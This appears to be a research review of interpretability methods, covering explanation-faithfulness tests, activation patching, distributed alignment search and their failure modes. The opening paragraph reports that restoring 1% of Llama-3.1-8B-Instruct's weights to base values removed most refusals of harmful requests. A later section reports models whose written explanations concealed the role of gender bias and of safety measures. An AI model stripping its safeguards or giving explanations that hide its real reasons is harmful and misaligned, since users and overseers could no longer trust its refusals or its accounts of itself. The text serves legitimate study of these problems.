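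They also applied the method to weights, by mixing an instruction-tuned model with its base model. Restoring the 1% of weights the method selected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their base values raised the model's score on a test of compliance with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0, and lowered its score on school mathematics problems only from 81.0 to 79.5. When a sampled version of integrated gradients selected the 1% instead, compliance rose only to 59.5, and the score on a test of instruction-following fell from 74.7 to 47.5, compared with a fall to 71.7 for the method's own selection. Changing the selected weights is therefore enough to remove most refusals, but other weights may also be involved, because the training searched for only one set that worked.

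## Testing explanations that a model writes in words

A written reason, such as "I chose candidate B for her problem-solving skills", doesn't identify a specific part of the network, so a researcher must turn it into a claim about an internal variable before testing it by patching. Some tests avoid this problem by changing the input and checking whether the written explanation mentions the change.

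### Changing the input and reading the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2023. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe a simple version in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. A researcher inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. If the model changes its answer but its new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

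An explanation can easily pass for the wrong reason. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, point out that a model that repeats the whole input in its explanation will almost always mention the inserted word. An explanation also passes by default if the answer stays the same, which happened in 10% to 70% of cases for the instruction-tuned models they tested. An unchanged answer shows that the model's answer was robust to an odd word, but it doesn't test the explanation.

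In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edited whole concepts instead of inserting words. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and included a line about each candidate's strengths. Over 100 trials, the model picked the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The model's explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

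Their method compares two quantities for each concept. The first is its effect on the answer,

$$\mathrm{CE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x')\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the original question, $x'$ runs over $n$ versions with a different value of the concept, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. For the gender swap this is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42, whereas a concept with no effect scores 0. The second quantity is how often the explanations cite the concept as a reason, which for gender was never. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two quantities over all the concepts in a question. A second language model lists the concepts, writes the edited questions and judges what each explanation cites.

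On questions designed to elicit social bias, explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations misstated which evidence had influenced the models' answers.

The method needs only sampled answers, so it works on models whose weights are secret, but it can't check claims about intermediate steps. Suppose a model writes that the older candidate has more life experience. Editing her age can show that age affects the answer, but not whether the model inferred experience from it. Sometimes there is no word to edit. If a model explains that the director of the film *Persona* came from Sweden because the director was Ingmar Bergman, Bergman's name can't be edited because it isn't in the question.

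### Comparing the answer with the explanation

Yeo and colleagues use activation patching to find out whether the same internal states affect both the model's answer and its explanation. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, takes four steps:

1. The model answers a question and then writes an explanation.
2. The researchers replace a few words of the question so that a different answer becomes correct. For example, a sentence describes a room with blue curtains, and the model must decide whether it implies that the curtains are red. Changing "blue" to "red" turns the answer from no to yes.
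3. They run the model on the edited question, restore one hidden state from the original run, and record how much the probability of the original answer rises. Repeating this for every layer and every position from the edit onwards gives a table of effects, $C_a$.
4. They do the same for the probability of the original explanation, averaged over its tokens, which gives a second table, $C_e$.

The score is one minus the cosine distance between the tables, or equivalently

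$$\mathrm{CaF}=\frac{C_a\cdot C_e}{\|C_a\|\,\|C_e\|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the overall size of the effects, which may differ greatly between a short answer and a long explanation. Suppose restoring each of four hidden states raises the answer's probability by 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, respectively. If the effects on the explanation are 0.04, 0.02, 0 and 0.01, the score is 1. If they are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01, the score is 0.24, because the state that matters most to the answer has no effect on the explanation.

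They tested Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned version, on 100 questions per task with three random seeds. The table of their 2024 results shows scores multiplied by 100, with the pre-trained version first.

| Parameters | Commonsense questions | Sentence pairs | Illogical statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 13, 25 | 8, 11 | −6, 44 |
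| 9 billion | 18, 39 | 26, 41 | 24, 40 |
| 27 billion | 34, 37 | 34, 39 | 39, 51 |

The tuned version scored higher in all nine comparisons, averaging 36 against 21. Yeo and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning tends to make explanations more faithful. However, the prompts for the pre-trained models included three worked examples and those for the tuned models included none, which may account for some of the gap. The gap was also small for the largest models on two of the three tasks.

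A bigger problem is that an explanation can be false even when the tables are similar. Suppose the model picks the nurse because she is a woman, then justifies the choice by mentioning her problem-solving skills. If the hidden states above "woman" drive both the choice and the explanation, the tables would match closely even though the explanation leaves out the real reason. A true explanation could also get a low score, because describing a reason may take computation that acting on it doesn't.

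Some of the agreement also comes from the design of the test. Restoring "blue" before the first layer undoes the edit, so that entry will be large in both tables whenever the explanation depends on the colour of the curtains at all.

### Looking for the concept that the explanation names

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) object in *NeuroFaith* that such comparisons ignore what the hidden states represent. In their method, a second language model extracts the concepts that the explanation names. The researchers then test each concept inside the run that produced the answer and score the explanation by the share of concepts that pass.

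In one of their examples, they asked a model for the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, and it correctly answered "William Chomsky". Its explanation, however, named the spouse as Morris Halle. An input test that had inserted the words "the spouse of" would pass this explanation, because it mentions the spouse. But when the researchers decoded the hidden states, they found Noam Chomsky, William's son, and no trace of Halle.

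For two-step questions like this one, they decode hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a separate prompt with the question "What is the following?" and has the model describe it in words. They decode the hidden states at the last token of the starting name, from several early-to-middle layers (seven in each Gemma model). They count the explanation as faithful if any of the decoded texts mentions the person or thing named in it.

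Bhan and colleagues report that right answers tend to come with more faithful explanations. This was true for three of the four models, but the smallest Gemma's explanations scored 48.4% for faithfulness when its answers were right and 57.6% when they were wrong. In the largest Gemma, the correct intermediate name was missing from the decoded texts for about 35% of right answers. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the model may take a shortcut from the question to the answer. Patchscopes may also have missed the name, in which case the test would wrongly count a faithful explanation as unfaithful.

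Like a probe, this version can't show that the model used the name it detected. Their second version, for classifying texts, does intervene. For each concept, such as "financial markets", they average the hidden states of texts that contain it, subtract the average for texts that don't, and call the difference $v$. They then remove the concept by degrees from the hidden state $h$ at the last token,

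$$h \leftarrow h-\lambda v,\qquad \lambda=0,\ 0.1,\ \dots,\ 1$$

and fit a straight line to the probability of the predicted class as $\lambda$ grows. If removing "financial markets" lowers the probability of "business" from 0.90 to 0.60, the slope is about −0.3, and the concept supported the prediction. (As printed, their formula counts a concept as important only if the slope is positive, which would reverse the test. This is probably a slip in the text, but if the code does the same, the scores mean the opposite of what they appear to.)

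The scores for explanations of right answers were:

| Model | Two-step questions (concept detected) | News articles (concept removed) | Legal clauses (concept removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 48.4% | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 60.8% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2, 27 billion | 68.8% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 51.1% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

The scores in the last two columns need a baseline. A concept passes if its slope has the right sign and is statistically significant, however small. But the model always gives the same probability for a given $\lambda$, so the eleven points on each line contain no sampling noise, and significance mostly reflects how straight the line is. An arbitrary direction could therefore pass about half the time. Against that baseline, Mistral's 94.8% on legal clauses is impressive, but the Gemma scores of 53% to 59% are hard to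 tell from chance. Running the test with random directions would show whether they are better than chance.

The result also depends on finding the right concept in the right place. Replacing the language model that extracts concepts gave scores that correlated at about 0.9 with the originals, and checking a single hidden state instead of all the chosen ones changed the scores by only about 10%. The method is therefore fairly stable, but it can still pick the wrong direction. The news concepts include "global politics", "international relations" and "foreign affairs", which must often occur in the same articles. Their directions probably overlap, so removing one would remove part of the others, and an explanation that names the wrong concept may pass the test.

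### Checking the metrics with edited knowledge

Faithfulness scores are hard to check because nobody knows which ordinary explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava therefore construct cases where the answer should be known. They edit one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

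A good metric $F$ should give the faithful explanation $u$ a higher score than the unfaithful one $v$. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs in the set $Z$ for which it does:

$$D(F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf{1}\bigl[F(u)>F(v)\bigr]$$

The study tested seven metrics with two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. Each metric has eight results, one for each model on each task, and random scores would give a result of about 0.5. Some metrics apply to explanations written after the answer, and others to a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before it answers.

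| Metric | What it checks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Does the explanation mention a word that changed the answer? | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulatability | Does the explanation help another model predict the answer? | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | Do the same input tokens matter to the answer and the explanation? | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | The same | 0.318 | 0.939 |
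| Early answering | Does cutting the reasoning short change the prediction? | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Does replacing the reasoning with dots change it? | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | Does an error in the reasoning change it? | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | Does the prediction survive a rewording? | 0.509 | 0.609 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, but it scored above 0.5 with statistical significance in only five of eight results. No metric did so on multi-step reasoning.

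A score of 0.000 means that the metric can't separate the two explanations in a pair, not that it rates the unfaithful one higher. A tie counts as a failure, and a metric that answers only yes or no will usually give both explanations the same score. The researchers wrote most of the explanations in advance, so neither explanation in a pair would normally mention a randomly inserted word. The same effect appears in Zaman and Srivastava's comparison of two forms of the filler-token test. On Qwen's fact-checking results, the yes-or-no form scored 0.008, and the form that measures the change in probability scored 0.824.

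The benchmark also depends on whether the edits worked. To check this, the researchers measured how often the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. The extreme CC-SHAP results, such as 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen, come from the analogy task, so they are weak evidence.

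Most of the experiments edit the model by adding the false fact to its prompt, without changing its weights. The model might then assign a high probability to "Rihanna is a researcher" just because the prompt says so, even if it used its older knowledge to answer the question. Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, a method that rewrites facts in the weights. The metrics' results with MEMIT correlated at 0.90 or more with those from the prompt edits, but were lower on average.

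The benchmark included neither Causal Faithfulness nor NeuroFaith. CC-SHAP closely resembles Causal Faithfulness but uses Shapley values over input tokens instead of patching effects, so its mixed results may not apply to Causal Faithfulness. Bhan and colleagues extended the benchmark's approach to their own method and report that their method beat an inserted-word test and an attribution comparison in six of nine settings.

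### Training an explainer on interventions

Another approach uses interventions while training the system that writes the explanations. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) do this for classifiers that take both an image and text, such as one that decides whether a meme is offensive. The classifier has an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a small network that turns the vector into a label. Neither changes during training.

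The explainer passes the encoder's vector to GPT-2, which writes the explanation. A further network converts GPT-2's word scores back into a vector, and a copy of the classifier's last stage predicts the label from it. Training minimises four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}}$$

The first training objective makes GPT-2 imitate human-written explanations. The second makes the copy predict the same label as the original. The third uses an interchange intervention. At each step, the researchers choose 20% of the neurons in the original and the copy, overwrite their activations in a source run with those from a base run, and penalise any difference between the resulting predictions. The fourth keeps the weights of the original and the copy similar.

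Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the complete explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier. They also report that it beats other methods on their own faithfulness metric, which they adapted from Atanasova and colleagues' test. But users read only the sentence, and the proof doesn't show that the sentence gives the classifier's reason. The copy receives GPT-2's scores for its entire vocabulary, summed over the length of the text. These tens of thousands of numbers could encode the label even if the chosen words don't express the reason for it. GPT-2 learns which words to use by imitating people's explanations of the pictures, not explanations of the classifier. If a classifier flags a meme because of its font, none of the four terms would train GPT-2 to mention fonts.

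Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train a model to state the result of a patching experiment, so anyone can check its explanation by running the patch. In their example, the base prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and the source prompt is "Rome is the capital of". They copy an activation from the source run into the base run and record whether the model's answer changes, and to what. They then give an explainer model the base prompt, the copied activation and the place where they inserted it, and train it to write the outcome, such as "changes to Italy".

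The explainer starts as a copy of the target model or as a different model. Results for explaining Qwen3-8B, where an exact match requires both parts of the outcome to be right, were:

| Explainer | Patching, exact match | Removing a hint, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

In the second task, the researchers add a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer predicts what the answer would be without the hint. Before training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although about half the answers did change.

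Li and colleagues take Qwen's advantage over Llama as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. They use "own" loosely, because training changes the explainer but not the target. The advantage may also have a more mundane explanation. A copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, and Llama can't. In the patching task, the copied vector is already in a form Qwen's later layers can use, while Llama has to learn to read it. A related experiment on describing features of Llama-3.1-8B supports this. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion one, but made up much of the difference on SAE features when the researchers first trained a mapping between the two models' activations.

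The trained Qwen can predict the results of many interventions on a model like itself, though more than a third of its patching predictions were wrong in some respect. The experiments used set questions about short factual sentences, so they don't test whether the same training makes a model more truthful when a user asks why it preferred one candidate to another. Li and colleagues advise checking a model's reports about itself against direct experiments whenever the stakes are high.

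## How an intervention test can give the wrong verdict

A true explanation can fail an intervention test if redundancy or self-repair hides the effect of a component that matters. A false explanation can also pass, because the intervention may put the network in a state that no input produces, or a learned direction may affect the output by a route the network doesn't normally use. A very flexible alignment between the algorithm and the network can perform the algorithm's computation itself, and several different algorithms may predict the same results.

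### States that no input produces

Copying only part of a layer from another run often gives the network a state it has not reached before, whereas copying the whole layer reproduces a state from that run. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with the source run at (1,0) and the base run at (0,1). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (1,1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some swaps leave the region that activations naturally occupy unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

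They also measured this in trained models for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes' activations, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and the version of DAS used on Alpaca. In each case the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate any of the methods.

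Whether the shift matters depends on the later layers and on the claim being tested. If the next weight matrix maps the shift to zero, the next layer's output doesn't change. If later layers respond only to whether a value is positive, replacing 3 with 1 doesn't affect them, even if 1 never occurs alongside the other activations. A shift can lead to the wrong verdict when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

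Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how an intervention test can give the wrong verdict. The network has three hidden units and outputs "A" if their sum is above zero. To test whether a certain vector carries the difference between classes A and B, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes' activations to the activations of two B examples.

| Example | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
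|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B, both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, second, after the addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B examples become A, as the hypothesis predicts, but the first changes only because unit 3 fires, which it never does on a natural example of either class.

As a check, they move the altered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A examples. The answer "A" then disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused that answer. But the check is too blunt, because it also undoes the change in the second B example, which used only unit 1, as a natural A example does. It moves both altered activations to the midpoint between the A examples, where the sum is exactly zero, so the network wouldn't classify even the average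 of the two A examples as A.

A patch can also seem harmless on the prompts a researcher tries but change the answer on others. In an extended version of the network, with a third class C and an extra context signal, the patched run switches from A to C when the signal passes 0.75, although natural runs never produce C when the signal is below 1.

All of these hidden routes are in hand-built networks. Nadaf cites the work as showing that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious, but these experiments don't establish that. Nadaf's software flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural average, which counts standard deviations and allows for correlations, exceeds 2. That threshold makes sense for a single number, but in $d$ dimensions a typical natural activation is about $\sqrt{d}$ away. For a vector of 4,096 numbers that is 64, so the software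 would flag nearly everything unless it first reduced the number of dimensions. Comparing the distances of patched activations with those of held-out natural activations would be safer.

Researchers can also discourage unnatural states while learning the alignment. The algorithm determines which variable values a patched activation should represent, so Grant and colleagues average the natural activations that have those values and penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. On synthetic data, they learned alignments on one group of classes and tested them on another. Larger distances from natural activations during training went with lower IIA on the new group, and distance accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA. They caution that reducing the distance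 lowers the risk of hidden routes but doesn't eliminate it.

### A direction that borrows its effect

A learned direction can combine one part that varies with the input but affects nothing and another that affects the output but never varies. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number $x$ into the hidden units $h_1$ and $h_3$, leaves $h_2$ dormant at zero, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$. The output is $x$ and comes entirely from $h_3$, since $h_1$ is unused.

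Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. In the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the base is at (1,0) and the source is at (5,0). We patch along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The source is $4/\sqrt2$ further along this direction than the base, so the patch adds 2 to each of the base's coordinates and moves it to (3,2).

| Copied from the source | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
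| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Coordinate along the diagonal | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The diagonal passes every swap that $h_3$ passes, so both have an IIA of 100%. But swapping along the diagonal works only because it gives $h_2$ a value it never has in a natural run.

Transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in the task with John and Mary. They searched the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work on the circuit had found to make no significant contribution, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the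 logit difference between the names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model on average prefers the other name.

| Patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that provably can't influence the output eliminates most of the direction's effect. Copying the entire MLP activation slightly favours the original name. The effect persists with new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain it. A direction found after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones had an even stronger effect.

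The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect and has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name mover heads' attention is most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues regard this direction as a genuine success for DAS.

They found the same problem with factual recall. Patching an MLP activation along one direction could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although copying the entire activation did almost nothing. They showed these patches are closely related to a popular way of editing facts by changing an MLP's weights. That would explain why such edits can work in layers that don't appear to store the fact, and it means a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores it.

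### The reply from the inventors of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that removing the disconnected part would also rule out $h_3$, which both sides accept as the real route. Part of the $h_3$ direction is disconnected too, since raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove that part and patch along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

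This result depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and the remainder is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of exactly 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The rescaled check doesn't help Makelov and colleagues either, because it also gives 5 for the diagonal. The network has only one output, so every direction with any effect leaves the same remainder. The toy example therefore can't show whether the check works, and the MLP in GPT-2, with 768 outputs, is a fairer test.

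Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can include them. They would treat a confirmed case as a discovery about the network's latent structure. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 answers 91.6% of the original questions correctly, so they would conclude that the search had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components contribute to it, so a component that shifts it by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

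Makelov and colleagues concede that the axes in the toy network are arbitrary. Another set of axes would make the diagonal the real route and split $h_3$ into a disconnected part and a dormant part. In a transformer, however, the same change of axes would have to mix an MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream, which are separate components.

On how GPT-2 normally does the task, the −8% is more informative than either side's terminology. If the layer 8 MLP passed the order of the names to later heads, copying its whole activation should push the answer towards the other name. It doesn't, so the explanation is wrong unless two parts of the MLP carry the signal and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues find that implausible, because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. The two sides may have been closer than their titles suggest,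 since Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) include Geiger, who also signed the reply, as an author of the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn the comparison with the whole activation into a general check. They prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction.

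The three-unit network is linear, so the effects of copying a direction and copying the remainder add up exactly to the effect of copying all three units. Copying all three moves the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Copying only the direction with the largest possible effect moves it by 8.3, to 9.3, and copying the remainder moves it by −4.3. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more certain, so training pushes it toward directions like this one.

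They compared the two effects in six small language models, at many layers and regions of the sentence. DAS moved the output significantly further than the whole activation did at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B read the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Swapping in the opposite review would change the log-odds of the answer by $T$. Copying the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 changed them by 0.09 $T$, while copying only the DAS direction changed them by 0.86 $T$. The DAS effect fell to about 0.09 $T$ when they held the attention weights fixed, so most of it came from making the last word attend more to "cherished". Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of to maximise the desired answer, so the training objective was responsible for most of it.

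At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 $T$. On CausalGym, a published benchmark, the typical DAS score was two to three times the score for copying the whole activation. Ranking methods by effect size therefore favors the method that searches for the largest effect.

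This check compares only the sizes of effects. The diagonal passes because it moves the toy network's output by 4, as much as the whole activation does. A part can have a larger effect than the whole even when nothing is wrong with the part. This happened in Wong and colleagues' multiple-choice test, where the whole vector also brought in the content of a different option. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore advise against counting the excess as extra evidence, but they don't advise rejecting the direction.

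### Alignments that do the computing

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any reversible function of a layer's activations. The researcher applies the function, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and reverses it. They prove that every algorithm for a task then abstracts every network, for swaps whose values come from real inputs, under five assumptions:

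- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends largely on the second assumption. If every input leaves a unique activation, the function can identify the input from its activation and look up the value that the algorithm would compute. It can then map each swapped combination to an activation that produces the required output. Building such a function requires complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

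The theorem doesn't apply to the network that stores $x+y$ and $z$, because (1,2,3) and (0,3,3) give it the same hidden values. But Sutter and colleagues argue that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different hidden values. If so, such a network that adds correctly would pass for both orders of addition, even if every swap must match, and the swaps would add nothing to an ordinary test of its answers.

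The theorem doesn't show that such a function can be learned from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one, starting with the equality task on which Geiger and colleagues had first tried DAS. With rotations, the proposed equalities became much harder to find in the network's third layer. With a non-linear function, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first object, the IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of function. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the functions they used, since the information seemed to be present.

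Their second task was the one with two names, tested in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear function reached a perfect IIA in untrained models of every size. Rotations came close to a perfect IIA only in the largest model after full training.

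A model can fail the task and still pass every swap tested. Copying an activation back into its own run would expose the failure, but such swaps are a tiny share of randomly drawn pairs. Reporting the network's own accuracy next to its IIA reveals the problem, since an IIA far above that accuracy must come largely from the alignment.

### Restricting the map or testing it on new inputs

The obvious response is to allow only linear alignments. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store causal variables non-linearly, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that does. This is encouraging, though researchers have mostly searched large models with linear tools. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about linear maps from brain activity to models, which some consider too permissive and others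 too restrictive.

Sutter and colleagues want researchers to recognise the restriction as an assumption about how networks encode information, which the swaps alone can't justify, though they don't object to using it. The restriction also doesn't prevent every false result, because the diagonal in the three-unit network is linear.

Another reply is to require that the alignment also work on new inputs, where a lookup table would fail. This helps only if the new inputs differ enough from the training data, since the scores for untrained networks already came from held-out data of the same kind. A harder test changes something that should be irrelevant to the variable, as when Wu and colleagues moved Alpaca's price limits or put unrelated text before the instruction. The theorem doesn't settle how well a non-linear alignment of an untrained network would hold up under such changes, so that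 would have to be tested.

### Several algorithms, one network

Even a simple linear alignment can fit two incompatible algorithms. Consider a network that copies $x$, $y$ and $z$ into three hidden units and adds all three in one step. It never computes a partial sum. But a researcher can align $x+y$ with the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $y+z$ with $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$. With (1,2,3) as the base and (4,5,9) as the source, the swaps give:

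| Proposed algorithm | Hidden units after the swap | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x+y)+z$ | 4, 5, 3 | 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $x+(y+z)$ | 1, 6.5, 7.5 | 15 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

The same happens for every pair of inputs, so both algorithms have an IIA of 100%, though neither describes how this network adds. We can see this by copying only the first unit, which changes $x$ and leaves $y$ alone. That would be impossible if the layer had already merged them into a sum. Geiger and colleagues used a similar check when they found that what looked like BERT's representation of an entailment relation was really a representation of a pair of words.

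In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues enumerated candidate explanations of small networks that compute logical functions. They found that several algorithms could align with one network and that one algorithm could align with different parts of it. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, which means that the evidence doesn't single out one answer, however much of it there is.

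Either order of addition is adequate for predicting what a particular swap will do. But showing which sum the network computes first requires an intervention for which the rival algorithms give different outputs, and more swaps of the same kind won't help. The rivals should include one in which the network hasn't yet computed the variable at all.

### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers can estimate how often a test accepts false explanations by running it on models whose mechanism is known. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a program written in a small language into the weights of a transformer. The researcher knows what each attention head and MLP does because the program specifies it. But compiled weights are much sparser and tidier than trained ones, so a test that works on them may fail on a trained model.

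In 2024, Gupta and colleagues tried to make such models more realistic by training them, and introduced the resulting collection of transformers as InterpBench. Interchange intervention training adjusts a network until the results of swapping its activations match those of an algorithm, but components that the algorithm doesn't mention may still influence the answer. To prevent this, the strict version used for InterpBench also swaps the activations of those components and penalises any change in the output. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained this way kept the circuits of the Tracr programs while having more realistic weights. They also trained a model with a circuit for the task with two names.

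A researcher can use such models to check whether a test accepts the right algorithm and rejects close alternatives, such as one with two steps in the wrong order. Success on these models is weaker evidence that the test works on large language models, and the same limit applied to heat-maps tested on networks with hand-set weights. Non-identifiability also complicates the scoring, because a second algorithm that the test accepts may also describe the trained network correctly, in which case accepting it is not an error.

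### Controls on the model under study

When the mechanism is unknown, controls show what score the method would reach if that mechanism were absent. The researcher repeats the whole procedure, including the search for an alignment, on an untrained copy of the network. A high score on the untrained copy means that the search can create the result. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, CausalGym found that distributed alignment search (DAS) produced effects at every position in newly initialised models.

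Repeating the search at a location where the explanation predicts no effect can catch errors that a test on an untrained network misses. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP is an example, because earlier work had suggested that this MLP played no significant part. CausalGym also uses arbitrary labels as a control and subtracts the score on them from the score on the real task. After this subtraction, DAS scored no higher than copying the whole activation for the typical task at seven of nine model sizes, although its raw scores were much higher.

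Held-out pairs can share inputs with the training pairs. A hundred inputs give 10,000 ordered pairs, and if a researcher sets aside 2,000 of them at random, nearly every input in the test will also have appeared in training. It is safer to divide the inputs first and form pairs within each part. In language tasks, the names and sentence templates should also differ between the parts. Makelov and colleagues found that overfitting was a concern when they trained DAS on only a few names.

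### An interval for the IIA

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 independent pairs and the network matches the algorithm on 860 of them. The IIA is 0.86, but another 1,000 pairs would give a slightly different figure. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out how to attach an interval to such scores. If the researcher fixed the number of pairs $n$ beforehand, an interval that contains the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ extends on either side of the score by

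$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

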